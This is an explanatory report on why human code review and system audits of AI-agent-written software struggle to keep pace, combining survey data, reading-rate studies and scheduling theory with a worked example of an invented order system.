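# Why human review of AI-built software fails as services and dependencies multiply

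## What is inspected, and an example system

In code review, a person or another program examines a change to a program, before or after the change joins a team's shared code. Software companies have long relied on it to catch mistakes and to keep more than one person familiar with each part of a product. The practice developed when people wrote the code, slowly enough for their colleagues to keep up. Since 2025, AI systems that write software on their own have taken over much of the writing, and many engineers now spend their days directing these systems and checking their work. Whether engineers can check enough depends on what they are trying to inspect and how the software is structured.

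### Services, dependencies and changes

Large software products usually consist of several programs. An online shop may run one program that shows the catalogue, another that takes payments and another that books deliveries. Each is a service, a separately running part of the system that other parts use through an interface, which is a fixed list of the requests the service accepts and the answers it returns. Teams split systems this way so that they can rewrite or restart one service, such as payments, without touching the others.

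The drawback of splitting a system into services is that the services must rely on one another. When the checkout service needs to charge a card, it sends a request to the payment service, and the sale goes through only if the payment service replies in the expected form. This direct reliance of one service on another is called a dependency. Dependencies have a direction, since checkout relies on payment but payment may not rely on checkout, and they form chains. A system's wiring is all of its dependencies, plus the permissions and settings that govern them. Much of the wiring can be in configuration files and access rules rather than program code, so a person could read every line of code in every service without seeing that part.

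A change is a set of code edits that someone proposes at one time. The code-hosting site GitHub calls it a pull request, and Meta calls it a diff. A change may correct one line or rewrite several files. The reviewer compares the old text with the new, asks questions, and approves the change or sends it back. An approved change then merges into the shared code.

*Beyond Code Generation* (Bhati, 2026), a survey of the evidence on coding agents, lists security, agreement on design, clear ownership and passing on knowledge as purposes of review alongside catching defects. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) treats review mainly as comprehension, citing earlier research in which reviewers named understanding the change as their main difficulty. On that view, an approval from someone who did not understand the change is worth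 very little.

### One change and the whole system

A system audit examines the whole system as it stands, including the connections between its parts. It can find faults that code review misses even when every review is done well. Suppose a pricing service returns prices without tax, and a twelve-line change makes it include tax. The code is tidy and the pricing service passes its own tests, so a reviewer who reads only those lines has no reason to object. But the invoicing service, which nobody changed, still adds tax to every price it receives, so customers now pay tax twice. An auditor who followed one price from the catalogue to the invoice would find the fault, and so might a reviewer who happened to know the invoicing service.

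Approving every change to a system is therefore not the same as auditing the system. An audit can't replace review either, because it goes out of date. If an audit takes three weeks and the code keeps changing during that time, the auditors will have described a version that is no longer running.

Agents widen the gap between the two because they can split one piece of work into many small changes that each look harmless. For this reason, Bodkin and colleagues propose an intermediate unit, the "contribution", which they define by its purpose and effect and which may span hundreds of agent sessions or many pull requests. Auditors would question the people responsible for a contribution about its design, behaviour and failure modes, and those people would have to answer without AI help. This procedure tests human understanding, so it would complement a system audit without replacing it. The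 proposal has not yet been piloted.

### How much of the code agents write

A coding agent is an AI system that carries out a software task by itself, from reading the existing code to proposing a finished change. Such systems now write most new code at the leading AI companies. Bodkin and colleagues put the AI-written share at 75% or more at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

The companies' own figures support this, though each company counts differently. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* puts the AI-written share of the company's merged code at more than 80% as of May 2026, up from low single digits before it released a preview of its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025. That figure covers lines of production code that Anthropic can trace to its Claude models. The company's leaders have publicly estimated 90% or more, but they include scripts and experimental code. Google's chief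 executive, Sundar Pichai, said in April 2026 that AI generated 75% of the company's new code, up from 50% the previous autumn and 25% in 2024, according to Semafor's *Google CEO says 75% of company’s new code is AI-generated* (2026). For OpenAI, Bodkin and colleagues cite a share of 80%, from an interview with its president, Greg Brockman.

Other companies report lower shares, and the industry-wide share is unknown. Microsoft's chief executive put his company's share at about 30% in April 2025 (Fortune, 2026). Sonar, which sells code-checking tools, asked technology professionals about the code they contributed in 2025, and the 979 who answered estimated that AI had generated or significantly assisted an average of 42% of it. EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026) warns against averaging this figure with Google's, because Google's describes a company's output and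 Sonar's reflects individuals' guesses about their own work. By October 2026, Pichai no longer considered the percentage relevant at Google, which now tracks productivity and quality, according to *Pichai diz que medir o código escrito por IA já não faz* (Fraga, 2026).

For planning an inspection, the amount of code matters more than the percentage written by AI, because reviewers have to read it whoever or whatever wrote it. The typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic cautions that lines of code measure quantity and overstate the gain in productivity, but reviewers still have to read the additional code. The company also says that human code review has become a new bottleneck. On GitHub, programmers and agents recorded roughly one billion commits (saved sets of edits) in all of 2025, and 275 million a week by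 mid-2026.

Bodkin and colleagues studied pull requests in more than 2,000 public code repositories belonging to AI developers and other organizations with notable AI projects. Between early 2024 and the second quarter of 2026, the median regular contributor's code output rose by 183%. The share of changes with no detectable AI involvement that received a human review held at about 80%. But human comments per thousand changed lines fell to less than half their earlier rate, for both AI-assisted and other changes. Cleaner code or automated reviewers could explain part of the fall. Still, reviews continued with less visible attention to the code, a change that approval records alone would not have shown.

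Agents also work for longer and in greater numbers than they did a year ago. Pichai said in the *Q1 2026 earnings call* (2026) that Google's engineers are "orchestrating fully autonomous digital task forces". OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) comes closer to a measurement, reporting that by mid-August the company's research organization was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour, whereas before June the agents' total running time had been less than the humans' working time. But over the preceding six months, people had still stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

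### What drives the burden

Three quantities determine how much inspection a system needs: its services, its dependencies and the tasks that agents carry out at the same time.

Each service adds code to review. Each dependency adds a place where two services can be inconsistent, as the pricing and invoicing services were about tax. The arrangement of dependencies also matters, because an auditor may need to understand one service before judging the next. With more concurrent tasks, changes arrive faster, and it becomes more likely that two agents starting from the same version of the code will make edits that work separately but break the software when combined.

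These quantities can grow at different rates. A new service adds only its own code but may add links to many existing services. A company can double its agents in an afternoon without adding a service, but doubling its experienced reviewers takes much longer.

### The example system

The rest of this report uses an invented order system as its example. The system takes orders for a retailer, charges customers and arranges delivery. Its numbers are illustrative, and readers can substitute their own.

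| Quantity | Value in the example |
|---|---|
| Services | 30 |
| Lines of code per service | 4,000 |
| Lines of code in the system | 120,000 |
| Dependencies | 75 |
| Longest dependency chain | 8 services |
| Reviewers | 6 |
| Reading time per reviewer | 4 hours a day |
| Review capacity | 24 reviewer-hours a day |
| Coding agents | 20 |
| Finished changes per agent | 3 a day |
| Changes arriving | 60 a day |
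| Changed lines per change | 200 |
| Changed lines arriving | 12,000 a day |

Four of the rows are calculated from the others. Thirty services of 4,000 lines make 120,000 lines. Six reviewers each do four hours of competent reading a day and spend the rest of their time on meetings, planning and other work, so the team's review capacity is 24 hours of reading a day. Twenty agents each make three changes of 200 lines every working day, which comes to 60 changes and 12,000 changed lines, a tenth of the size of the whole system. The agents may edit the same files repeatedly and leave others untouched, so this rate doesn't mean they replace the system every ten days.

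The 75 dependencies average 2.5 per service, though a real system would spread them unevenly. The longest chain might run from the shop's web page to checkout, orders, payments, fraud checks, customer accounts, access permissions and a store of settings. That is eight services joined by seven dependencies. The example has no circular dependencies, in which two services rely on each other directly or through others, because a chain that included a circle would have no end.

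The example also makes three assumptions to simplify the arithmetic. The system stays at 120,000 lines, as though the agents deleted as much as they added. Every reviewer can read every service equally well, which overstates the team's ability, because real reviewers know some parts far better than others. All changes are the same size, while real ones range from a single word to thousands of lines. Someone with a live system can replace most of the example's values with figures from its change records, but will probably have to ask the reviewers how many hours they spend reading.

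The example is modest by 2026 standards. OpenAI's million-line project is about eight times as large, and Cursor, which makes AI coding tools, has run many more agents. The example has 20 agents and six reviewers, or about 3.3 agents per reviewer. That is close to the ratio of 3.1 that OpenAI measured, although OpenAI compared agents' running time with all human labour in its research organization.

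### Which inspections growth defeats

An inspection fails as software grows if the work it requires rises faster than the hours available for it, so that either a backlog builds up or reviewers read less thoroughly. This is true of only some inspections, so the numbers above do not show that people cannot inspect large software.

Auditing one service in the example means reading 4,000 lines, and it would mean the same in a system of 300 services, provided that the neighbouring services accept and return what they are specified to. The work of reading every change grows in proportion to the number of agents, and a company could in principle hire reviewers in the same proportion. The number of combinations of services grows faster than the number of services, so hiring cannot keep up for long with the work of checking every combination.

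*Software Factories, Light and Dark* (Osmani, 2026) describes many agents feeding one review gate. Tests and security scans cost almost nothing to run there, and human judgment is the only step that does not scale. Osmani would let small, easily verified jobs through unread, such as a nightly task that fixes one kind of stylistic fault, but would have a person review changes to logins, billing and public interfaces. People can also review earlier, by reading a 200-line plan instead of the 2,000 lines of code that an agent would write from it. Osmani warns against leaving everything to machines, citing the software founder Dex Horthy, whose team ran an automated operation for about four months with nobody reading the code and ended up painstakingly debugging it by hand. One team's experience proves little about others, but it shows that a system can pass its tests even when its owners no longer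 understand it.

Automated reviewers also have measurable limits. When Anthropic ran its own reviewer over past changes, it found that the tool would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on claude.ai. This is a real gain, since human engineers had missed those bugs, but about two thirds would still have gone uncaught. Bhati also asks what independent evidence remains if one model writes a change and another approves it. Yet Bhati rejects having a person read every line, because output could then never exceed human review capacity, and argues instead for matching the scrutiny to the risk.

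How many contributions an inspector needs to sample depends on how common the fault is. If a tenth of all contributions would fail an audit, auditing 22 at random gives a 90% chance of finding at least one failure (1 − 0.9²² ≈ 0.90), a figure that Bodkin and colleagues use in planning a trial of their method. That chance is almost the same whether the company produces a thousand contributions or a million. But in the example system the agents finish 300 changes in a five-day week, and a random sample of 22 has only about a 7% chance of including the one change that would bring the shop down.

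## Estimating how long reading takes and what readers catch

Anyone planning a system audit needs to know how many hours of reading it involves. A rough estimate adds the time to read the code to the time to check the dependencies:

hours = (lines of code ÷ lines read per hour) + (dependencies × hours per dependency)

Reviewing the example system's 120,000 lines at 300 lines an hour takes 400 hours. Reviewing its 75 dependencies at two hours each takes another 150. The total of 550 reviewer-hours measures the amount of work, not how soon a team could finish it.

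Checking a dependency takes more than reading one service. Someone who reads the pricing service learns that it returns prices with tax. To check the invoicing service's dependency on it, the reviewer must also find where invoicing uses the price and whether that code assumes tax is included. The check should also cover what invoicing does when pricing is slow or returns an error, and whether the permissions give invoicing access to more data than it needs. Two hours per dependency is a planning assumption, which a team can replace by timing the check on ten of its own dependencies.

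The total is sensitive to both rates:

| Reading rate | 1 hour per dependency | 2 hours per dependency | 4 hours per dependency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 lines an hour | 875 hours | 950 hours | 1,100 hours |
| 300 lines an hour | 475 hours | 550 hours | 700 hours |
| 500 lines an hour | 315 hours | 390 hours | 540 hours |

Halving the reading rate from 300 to 150 lines an hour adds 400 hours, while doubling the time per dependency from two hours to four adds 150, so the reading rate is more important to get right for this system. If a system of the same size had more than 200 dependencies, checking them at two hours each would take longer than reading the code at 300 lines an hour.

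### Where the reading rate comes from

The rate of 300 lines an hour derives from studies of people reading other people's code, long before coding agents existed. *Design and code inspections to reduce errors in program development* (Fagan, 1976) described a formal procedure used at IBM. About four people studied the code separately, then met to look for errors together, leaving the solutions for later. For systems programming, Fagan gave conservative planning rates of 125 lines an hour for the private study and 150 for the meeting. Inspectors of a business program at the insurer Aetna went much faster, at 709 statements an hour in private study and 539 in the meeting.

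Every participant did both steps, so a planner has to combine the two rates. On systems code, each person spent almost 15 hours per thousand lines, or about 68 lines an hour overall. On the Aetna program, the combined rate was about 306 lines an hour, almost exactly the rate in the formula, but that is the rate for one member of a team. Four people inspecting the example system would spend a total of about 1,570 hours on the code alone at Aetna's pace, and about 7,000 at the systems-programming pace. A single reader covering 300 lines an hour is doing a much lighter inspection than the one Fagan described.

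At Aetna, the heavier inspections of design and code together found 38 errors per thousand statements, and testing individual modules found another eight. Acceptance testing and six months of use revealed no more, so Fagan credited the inspections with 82% of the errors. But the program had only 4,439 statements and two programmers, and the total omits any errors that had not surfaced by then.

Fagan allowed inspection teams at most two sessions of two hours a day, because most teams found fewer errors after two hours. The example assumes the same four hours of daily reading for each reviewer. Fagan also wanted a team to inspect everything again if corrections had changed more than 5% of the material. The example's agents can change that much of the system in half a day.

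Thirty years later, the toolmaker Smart Bear studied a lighter kind of review at Cisco, where developers read each change on screen before it joined the shared code. AgileConnection's *The Largest Case Study of Code Reviews—Ever* summarizes the study, in which 50 developers carried out 2,500 reviews over ten months, covering 3.2 million lines. Reviewers found far fewer defects per thousand lines when they had more than 200 lines to review. Smart Bear advised reading no more than 200 to 400 lines at a time, at less than 300 to 500 lines an hour, and stopping after 60 to 90 minutes. It concluded that a reviewer who goes faster than 1,000 lines an hour probably isn't looking at the code at all. The programming magazine Dr. Dobb's said reviews had the best results at about 300 lines an hour or less. A 200-line change in the example takes 40 minutes at that pace, which is within all of these limits.

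The Cisco figures are weaker evidence than they look. Smart Bear sold the review tool that Cisco used, and it observed ordinary work instead of assigning people to read at different speeds. Reviewers have to stop and describe each defect they find, so some reviews may have been slow because the reviewers found defects. Large changes may also contain fewer defects per line to begin with. Reading rates varied widely even when the authors, reviewers, files and sizes were similar, so 300 lines an hour is a reasonable default but a poor prediction of any one person's rate.

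Inspections are better judged by what they missed. *A Code Inspection Model for Software Quality Management and Prediction* (1988), from Bell Labs, used data from several hundred inspections and from later testing. Its model related effort per thousand lines of code to an inspection's effectiveness, so reviewers could use it to decide how long to prepare and how fast to read.

None of this work covers code written by agents. The 2026 studies described below measure comments, reviews and minutes per task, not lines per hour. A team that wants a current reading rate will have to time its own reviewers, and should also record what they miss.

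In *What Types of Defects Are Really Discovered in Code Reviews?*, Mäntylä and Lassenius classified 759 defects from nine industrial and 23 student reviews. Three quarters of them did not affect what the software visibly did. Fixing those defects made the code easier to understand and modify, which helps, particularly when the next reader has to work quickly. But a team that counts every review finding as a prevented failure will greatly overestimate how many failures its reviews prevent.

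### Reading beyond the change

Dividing a single change's length by the reading rate can badly underestimate how long the review takes. The twelve-line change that added tax to the shop's prices takes less than three minutes to read, but to find the fault, the reviewer must check the services that use those prices. In the example, an average of 2.5 other services rely directly on each service. At two hours each, checking them takes five hours, about 125 times as long as reading the change.

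Reviewers can skip this work for most changes, because most don't alter what a service returns. But they have to know the rest of the system well enough to tell which changes do.

Missing explanations also add to reading time. Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, surveyed 239 practitioners with code review experience in 31 countries. Respondents' willingness to review an agent's change depended on whether it had a limited scope, a reason that fitted the project, evidence beyond the automatic tests, and a person who would answer questions and maintain the code. When these are absent, the reviewer has to work out the purpose of the change from the code, and the line count doesn't reflect the extra time.

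Review comments offer some direct evidence that people draw on code outside the change. Farrag (2026), in *Reviewing Beyond the Change*, examined 92,042 comments that people had written on agents' changes in 2,034 GitHub repositories. A program checked whether the names in each comment referred to something that already existed elsewhere in the repository. In one case, an agent had edited a single file, and the reviewer's whole comment was an instruction to use an existing function in another file.

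About 6.5% of the comments named something outside the change. Coincidence explains little of this, since the same names matched only 1.1% to 1.4% of the time when Farrag looked them up in unrelated repositories of similar size. Such comments were more common in larger repositories. Their odds rose by a factor of 1.35 (95% interval 1.15 to 1.59) for every tenfold increase in the number of code files, which would raise a 6.5% share to about 8.6%.

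The rise appeared mainly between small repositories (fewer than about 300 code files) and mid-sized ones (up to about 3,000). The estimate for large repositories was too imprecise to show whether the rise continued. The pattern was nearly the same for changes without any sign of AI use, so it seems to be related to the size of the code and not to agents in particular. Farrag offers two possible explanations, which the data cannot separate: a larger repository may contain more existing code to point out, or its contributors may each see a smaller part of it and need more pointers.

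Farrag's program missed more references than it wrongly flagged. On agents' changes, it found about 59% of the true references, and about 82% of the comments it flagged were correct, which would put the real share nearer 9% or 10%. Even a perfect count would be little help in estimating reading time, because a reviewer who opens five other files, finds nothing wrong and approves the change leaves no comment to count. Farrag's result supports setting aside time to read outside the change, but it can't be used to work out how many hours.

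### Confident readers and silent defects

More reading time helps only if readers notice what is wrong. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) tested whether they do in *Looks Fine to Me* by planting defects in a coding agent's work. Thirty-six people with at least basic Python knowledge each used the agent to complete six short programming tasks. In two tasks, the agent's code was correct. In two others, it contained an error that made the automatic checks fail, and a comment explained the problem. In the remaining two, the code passed the checks but broke a less obvious requirement or failed on unusual input. The researchers called these errors silent defects.

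The instructions warned participants that the checks covered only basic functions and did not guarantee that the code met every requirement. Participants could reread the requirements, inspect and edit the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent. They moved on only when they were satisfied.

Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects for which the researchers had a usable result, or 39%. In 34 of the 43 cases where the defect remained, the participant rated their confidence that the code met all the requirements at four or five out of five. Average confidence was only slightly higher when participants had fixed the defect than when they had missed it, so an approval given in good faith was almost no guide to whether the defect was still there.

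Time was a better guide to whether participants caught the silent defect. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they caught it and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it. Some of the difference must be time spent repairing the defect after finding it, so the result does not prove that another five minutes of reading would have led participants to catch the defects they missed. Participants who caught the defect also spent more of their time not typing, 62% against 43%. This fits with people stopping to read and think, though Dissanayake and colleagues could not confirm that from the keyboard records. Neither eye movements nor heart rate reliably distinguished the successes from the failures.

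People's ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were a better guide to whether they had caught a defect than their confidence was, but only when comparing ratings from the same person. Sixteen participants caught one silent defect and missed the other, and on average they rated their checking almost a full point higher, on a five-point scale, for the task where they caught the defect. Comparing ratings between people was much less useful because they used the scale differently. A manager who asks six reviewers how carefully they read a change may therefore learn more from seeing which answers are unusual for that reviewer than from ranking the six against each other.

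The share of silent defects resolved also rose with skill, from 17% for beginners to 39% for intermediate programmers and 57% for advanced programmers, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. Catch rates varied even more by defect than by skill, from 8% on one task to 75% on another, so it would be a mistake to use the overall rate of 39% when planning for a different system.

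The effect of task order is the most worrying result for anyone who reviews a long series of changes. Participants caught a silent defect in 12 of 24 cases when it came immediately after a visible failure, but in only 1 of 11 when they had completed a correct task in between. The sample is small and the tasks differed in difficulty, although the gap remained after adjusting for difficulty. If this holds up in larger studies, a failure makes people more careful for only a short time, and a reviewer who has just approved several good changes is more likely to miss a defect in the next one.

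These results come from a laboratory, using single functions that the participants had never seen before and had no stake in. Professional reviewers may do better because they know their own systems and have to live with the consequences. But the participants had every requirement written down for them and never had to look beyond one file, advantages that a reviewer of the tax change would not have.

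### How often people review agents' changes

In real projects nobody knows in advance where the defects are, so researchers count the traces that reviewers leave. The results depend heavily on which traces they count.

In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) examined 33,596 changes made by AI agents in GitHub repositories with at least 100 stars, a rough mark of popularity. They found that 61% of the changes had no recorded review. AI agents alone reviewed another 23%, and a person visibly took part in reviewing only 16%.

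Review rates differ much more between projects than between agents and human authors, so these figures are not good evidence that people approve agents' work with little scrutiny. In repositories with changes from both agents and people, 71.1% of agents' changes received a review, compared with 65.5% of human changes. People took part in reviewing 30.1% of all agents' changes and 30.8% of all human changes in those repositories, reviewed or not. The 61% therefore comes largely from the other repositories, where about 74% of agents' changes had no recorded review.

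The content of those reviews differed more. On human changes, 94% of people's comments were ordinary review remarks. On agents' changes, 66% were, and another 26% were instructions to an AI agent, such as a request to fix a failing test. A person may give such an instruction after reading the change carefully or after seeing only that the test failed. Duma and colleagues classed every change without comments as unreviewed because they could not tell a silent approval from no review, so their figures are a lower bound on human attention. They did not adjust for the size or difficulty of the changes.

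Human review of agents' changes may also have become more common. In *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) tracked merged changes in public GitHub projects over time. In mid-2025, more than half of the agents' changes had received no human review. By early 2026, the unreviewed share had fallen towards the steady level for human changes, about 14%. Developers seem to have accepted agents' work unchecked at first and then begun to treat it more like anyone else's.

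Even this result depends on who counts as a reviewer. The developer who had started the agent was the only person to examine 40.1% of the agents' changes; the comparable figure for human changes was 21.5%. Agents' changes get more independent review than human ones if that developer counts as an independent reviewer, but less if the developer counts as the author because the agent followed their instructions. Agarwal and colleagues found both readings defensible. They also cite a contrary study by Yu and colleagues, in which individual reviewers approved more and commented less over time.

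Bodkin and colleagues covered a longer period, comparing the first quarter of 2024, when their methods detected no AI use, with the three quarters from late 2025 to June 2026. They counted a change as reviewed if a person other than its author had formally reviewed it. The review rate for AI-assisted changes was typically about eight percentage points below the steady 80% for other changes, but the gap disappeared when the researchers gave each contributor equal weight.

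People's comments per changed line fell more for AI-assisted changes than for others. Bodkin and colleagues counted only comments that people made on particular lines of code, in changes that a person had reviewed. By June 2026, the rate was 36% of its early-2024 level for AI-assisted changes and 46% for other changes.

Accounts that submit changes in bulk received much less attention from reviewers. The researchers found 42 accounts, which they called fleet operators, with at least 300 merged changes in a single quarter. People reviewed about half of these accounts' changes in early 2024 and less than 30% by the end of the study. In projects that were active throughout, the share fell less, to a typical 40%. People commented on lines of code in only 3% to 7% of the fleet operators' changes. Accounts qualified by volume, whether or not they used AI, so these figures show more about review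 at high output than about review of AI's code. The example's 20 agents finish about 3,900 changes a quarter, so if they shared one account, it would be well past the threshold.

Approvals with no written comment on the code help explain the gap between the 80% review rate and the 30% participation rate that Duma and colleagues found. Duma and colleagues could not see these approvals, which made up most human reviews in Bodkin's data. People had commented on the code in only 20% to 26% of changes outside the bulk accounts. At these rates, a day with 60 changes would have about 48 human approvals and 12 to 16 changes with a comment.

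### Less attention or cleaner code

Reviewers may be leaving fewer comments because they are paying less attention, but at least three other explanations each fit some of the evidence.

The simplest explanation is that reviewers wrote about as many comments as before while the amount of code grew. Bodkin and colleagues found that the median regular contributor's output rose 183%, which means 2.83 times as much code. If the number of comments had stayed the same, comments per line would have fallen to 35% of their earlier level, close to the 36% that the researchers found for AI-assisted changes. The match may be a coincidence, since one figure describes a typical contributor and the other pools all the changes. But the calculation shows that the rate could fall this far without any reviewer working less hard. Each line would still get less scrutiny, and the risk of missing a defect depends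 on how closely each line is checked.

The drop in comments would be harmless if it happened because agents write cleaner code than people do, leaving reviewers less to say. But comments should then have fallen mainly on AI-assisted changes, and they also fell by more than half on changes with no detected AI use. This is weak evidence, because the researchers could detect AI use in only 17% of changes and must have missed it in many others. Stronger evidence comes from Zhong and colleagues' analysis of 278,790 review conversations, cited by Rahman and colleagues. It found that AI-generated code went through 11.8% more rounds of review than human code, which would be unexpected if it arrived in better condition. Some of the extra rounds, however, may just be people giving the agent its next instruction.

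Automated reviewers may also have taken over some of the commenting. In the repositories that Duma and colleagues compared, AI agents wrote 72% of the review comments on agents' changes and 56% of those on human changes. Mäntylä and Lassenius showed that most defects people find in review concern how readable the code is. If automated reviewers now make those comments, people could write half as many and still catch as many faults in how the software works. Comment counts alone can't show whether people still catch those faults.

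Smart Bear faced the same problem at Cisco, and its solution is still useful. In about 15% of the reviews, the author had added explanatory notes for the reviewers, who then found hardly any defects. The authors may have discovered their own mistakes while writing the notes, or the notes may have led reviewers to check only what the author pointed out. The researchers read 300 of these reviews, chosen at random, to see which was true. In many cases, reviewers had disputed the notes and thought about effects elsewhere in the code, so AgileConnection favours the first explanation.

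A team with falling comment rates could examine its own reviews in the same way, but approvals without comments leave no discussion to read, so it would need other records, such as which files the reviewer opened and for how long. It could also trace later failures to the changes that caused them and check whether a disproportionate share of those changes were approved without comment. The most direct test is to plant known defects and count how many the reviewers find, as Dissanayake and colleagues did. Repeating this every few months, and removing the planted defects before they reach customers, would show the team whether its reviewers still catch as much as they did when they commented more.

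## Dividing the review among people: the limit set by the longest chain

One reviewer who reads for four hours a day would need about 138 working days to finish the 550-hour audit of the example system. Six reviewers would need 23 days if they shared the work evenly, and sixty would need just over two. Speed matters because the agents keep changing the system during the audit. But extra reviewers save this much time only if they never have to wait for one another.

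### Total work and the critical path

The total work, W, is the 550 hours of reading and checking, and p is the number of reviewers. The critical path, S, is the length in hours of the longest chain of steps that must be done one after another.

Suppose reviewers must understand a service before they can judge the services that rely on it. On the example's longest chain, they would start with the store of settings and work back to the shop's web page. Reading eight services at 13.3 hours each takes about 107 hours, and checking the seven dependencies between them takes another 14. That makes S about 121 hours, or 30 working days. The example's services are all the same size, but in a real system a short chain of large services may take longer than a long chain of small ones.

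An audit can't finish in less than W/p hours, because the reviewers have to get through all the work between them. It can't finish in less than S hours either, because each step on the chain has to wait for the one before. Chekuri and Kim (2009), in *Multiprocessor Scheduling with Precedence Constraints*, give both limits for jobs running on computer processors, and the reasoning is the same for people. The minimum time is the larger of the two:

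time ≥ max(W/p, S)

For six reviewers, W/p is 92 hours and S is 121, so the audit takes at least 30 days.

The upper limit comes from Graham (1966), in *Bounds for Certain Multiprocessing Anomalies*, who assumed that anyone who is free takes the first task on a list that is ready to start. Nobody sits idle while there is something to do. Under that rule:

time ≤ W/p + S(1 − 1/p)

The limit follows from dividing the audit into hours when everyone is reading and hours when someone is waiting. Someone waits only when every unstarted task depends on one that a colleague is still doing. Graham showed that the tasks holding people up belong to a single chain, so the hours with waiting add up to at most S. In the worst case, one person does S hours of work while everyone else waits, and the full team shares the remaining W − S. The audit then takes S + (W − S)/p hours. MIT's *Homework 5* asks students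 to prove the limit in this form, which rearranges into the formula above.

Six reviewers would need at most 192 hours, or 48 days. Sixty reviewers would still need 30 to 32 days. Ten times the staff would therefore save at most 16 days in the worst case and none in the best.

Chen (2025), in *Scheduling Theory and Parallel Loops*, calls W/S the parallelism of a job, the greatest speedup that any number of workers can achieve. In the example, W/S is about 4.6, so with five or more reviewers the longest chain sets the minimum time.

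If a team starts on the longest chain immediately, the audit could end close to day 30. While one person works along that chain, the other five have about 600 hours of reading time for the remaining 430 hours of work, which is sufficient if enough of that work is ready early. A team that begins with easy, unconnected services and puts off the store of settings will finish later.

Finding the best order is hard even for a computer when there are many tasks, as Chekuri and Kim explain, and plausible rules for choosing an order can backfire. Graham constructed cases in which adding a worker made the whole job take longer, because it changed who did which task and a critical one started late. In theory, going from six workers to seven could lengthen a job by up to 71%. These cases are contrived, but they show that a bigger team can be slower even without the usual causes, training and meetings.

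### Amdahl's law

Amdahl's law describes a similar limit in computing. Amdahl (1967) observed that about 40% of the instructions computers executed managed data, and that this work seemed to be sequential. A specialized machine might halve that share but was very unlikely to reduce it by a factor of three. Amdahl concluded that this overhead would limit a computer to five to seven times its sequential speed, however many processors worked on the rest.

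Amdahl's article contains no equations, but the usual formula is:

speedup = 1 / (s + (1 − s)/p)

Here s is the share of the work that must happen in sequence. In the example, s is 121/550, or 22%, so six reviewers would be 2.9 times as fast as one and finish in 48 days, exactly Graham's upper limit. The two figures match because Amdahl's formula assumes that nobody does anything else during the sequential part. In an audit, other reviewers can read unconnected services while one follows the chain, so the actual time can be as short as 30 days.

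*The Novelty Bottleneck* (Liang, 2026) applies Amdahl's reasoning to people who direct and check AI agents. In its model, the sequential share is the share of decisions that an agent can't settle from what it already knows. In simulations, people spent 0.36 units of effort per decision when agents made fewer mistakes and corrected most of them, compared with 0.84 for weaker agents. Doubling the task still doubled the effort in both cases. This was almost inevitable, because the model assumes that a fixed share of decisions needs a person and that checking grows with output. Liang says the conclusion might not hold where software can verify the work automatically, or where agents learn during a task.

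For an audit, Liang's result concerns W, the total reading time. Doubling the code doubles W, but S, the time needed to review the longest chain, need not double, because new services may sit beside that chain instead of extending it. Faster reading would reduce both. At 600 lines an hour, W would fall to 350 hours and S to 67, and six reviewers could finish in 17 days. At the old pace, the review would take longer than that no matter how many reviewers were added. But 600 lines an hour is above the range that Smart Bear advised after its study at Cisco, so the team would probably miss more defects.

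### What forces reviewers to wait

The 30-day minimum holds only if reviewers must follow the chain in order. Six people could each start reviewing a different service on the first morning, so a planner should ask what would go wrong if they did.

A correction to one service can undo the review of another. A reviewer may approve checkout assuming that payments reports every declined card, and a colleague may then find that it doesn't and have payments changed. *An Exploration of Cross-Patch Collaborations via Patch Linkage in OpenStack* (Wang, Thongtanunam and colleagues, 2022) provides some evidence that reviews affect one another in this way. In OpenStack, a large family of interdependent open-source projects, developers can link one proposed change to another. Contributions that came through these links sometimes altered reviewers' votes or led the author to revise the change.

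Reviewing services without waiting for their dependencies can still be faster, even if some checks must be repeated. Suppose corrections to six of the example's services, a fifth of the total, change what those services accept or return. If an average of 2.5 services rely on each, reviewers must repeat 15 dependency checks, which takes 30 hours. That raises the total to 580 hours, which six people could finish in about 24 days, still sooner than if they followed the chain. If they also had to reread all 15 affected services in full, the total would be 780 hours, or about 33 days, which might be no faster than working in order. Further corrections found during the rereading would add more time. Whether it is better to wait therefore depends on how often corrections change a service's behaviour towards others, and how much of each earlier review remains valid.

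Changes that must be merged in a particular order can still be reviewed at the same time, though teams may assume they have to be read in that order too. *An ML-based Approach to Predicting Software Change Dependencies* (2025) describes an OpenStack change whose author had not linked it to another change that depended on it. A reviewer noticed and proposed the link, and the omission delayed the work. The merge order mattered here, but two people could still have read both changes at the same time.

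Repeated rounds of review lengthen the chain even when they involve little reading. According to *The End of Code Review* (2026), people who submit a change routinely wait more than 24 hours, and sometimes days, for usable feedback. If each of the eight services on the example's longest chain needed one correction, and each correction delayed the next step by a working day, the minimum would rise from 30 days to 38. An agent might make the correction in minutes, but the service would still have to wait for a reviewer to return to it.

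A shortage of people who know a service can cause delays that a dependency map does not show. If only one reviewer understands ten of the services, reading them takes that person 133 hours, or 33 working days, which is longer than the critical path even if the ten services do not depend on one another. The example leaves out this problem because any of its six reviewers can review any service.

### When reviews can proceed independently

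If no review has to wait for another, S is the time the longest single task takes, which is the 13.3 hours needed to read one service. S is about 15 hours if the reviewer of a dependency must first read one of the services it connects. The table uses 13.3 hours and shows the lower and upper limits in working days.

| Reviewers | Following the chain | Independent reviews |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 138 | 138 |
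| 6 | 30 to 48 | 23 to 26 |
| 12 | 30 to 39 | 11 to 15 |
| 60 | 30 to 32 | 3 to 6 |

Working independently helps the team of six less than it helps the larger teams, because six people have 23 days of reading to do either way. The team of sixty could finish in days instead of a month. A company that plans to hire many more reviewers should therefore first check whether they can work at the same time.

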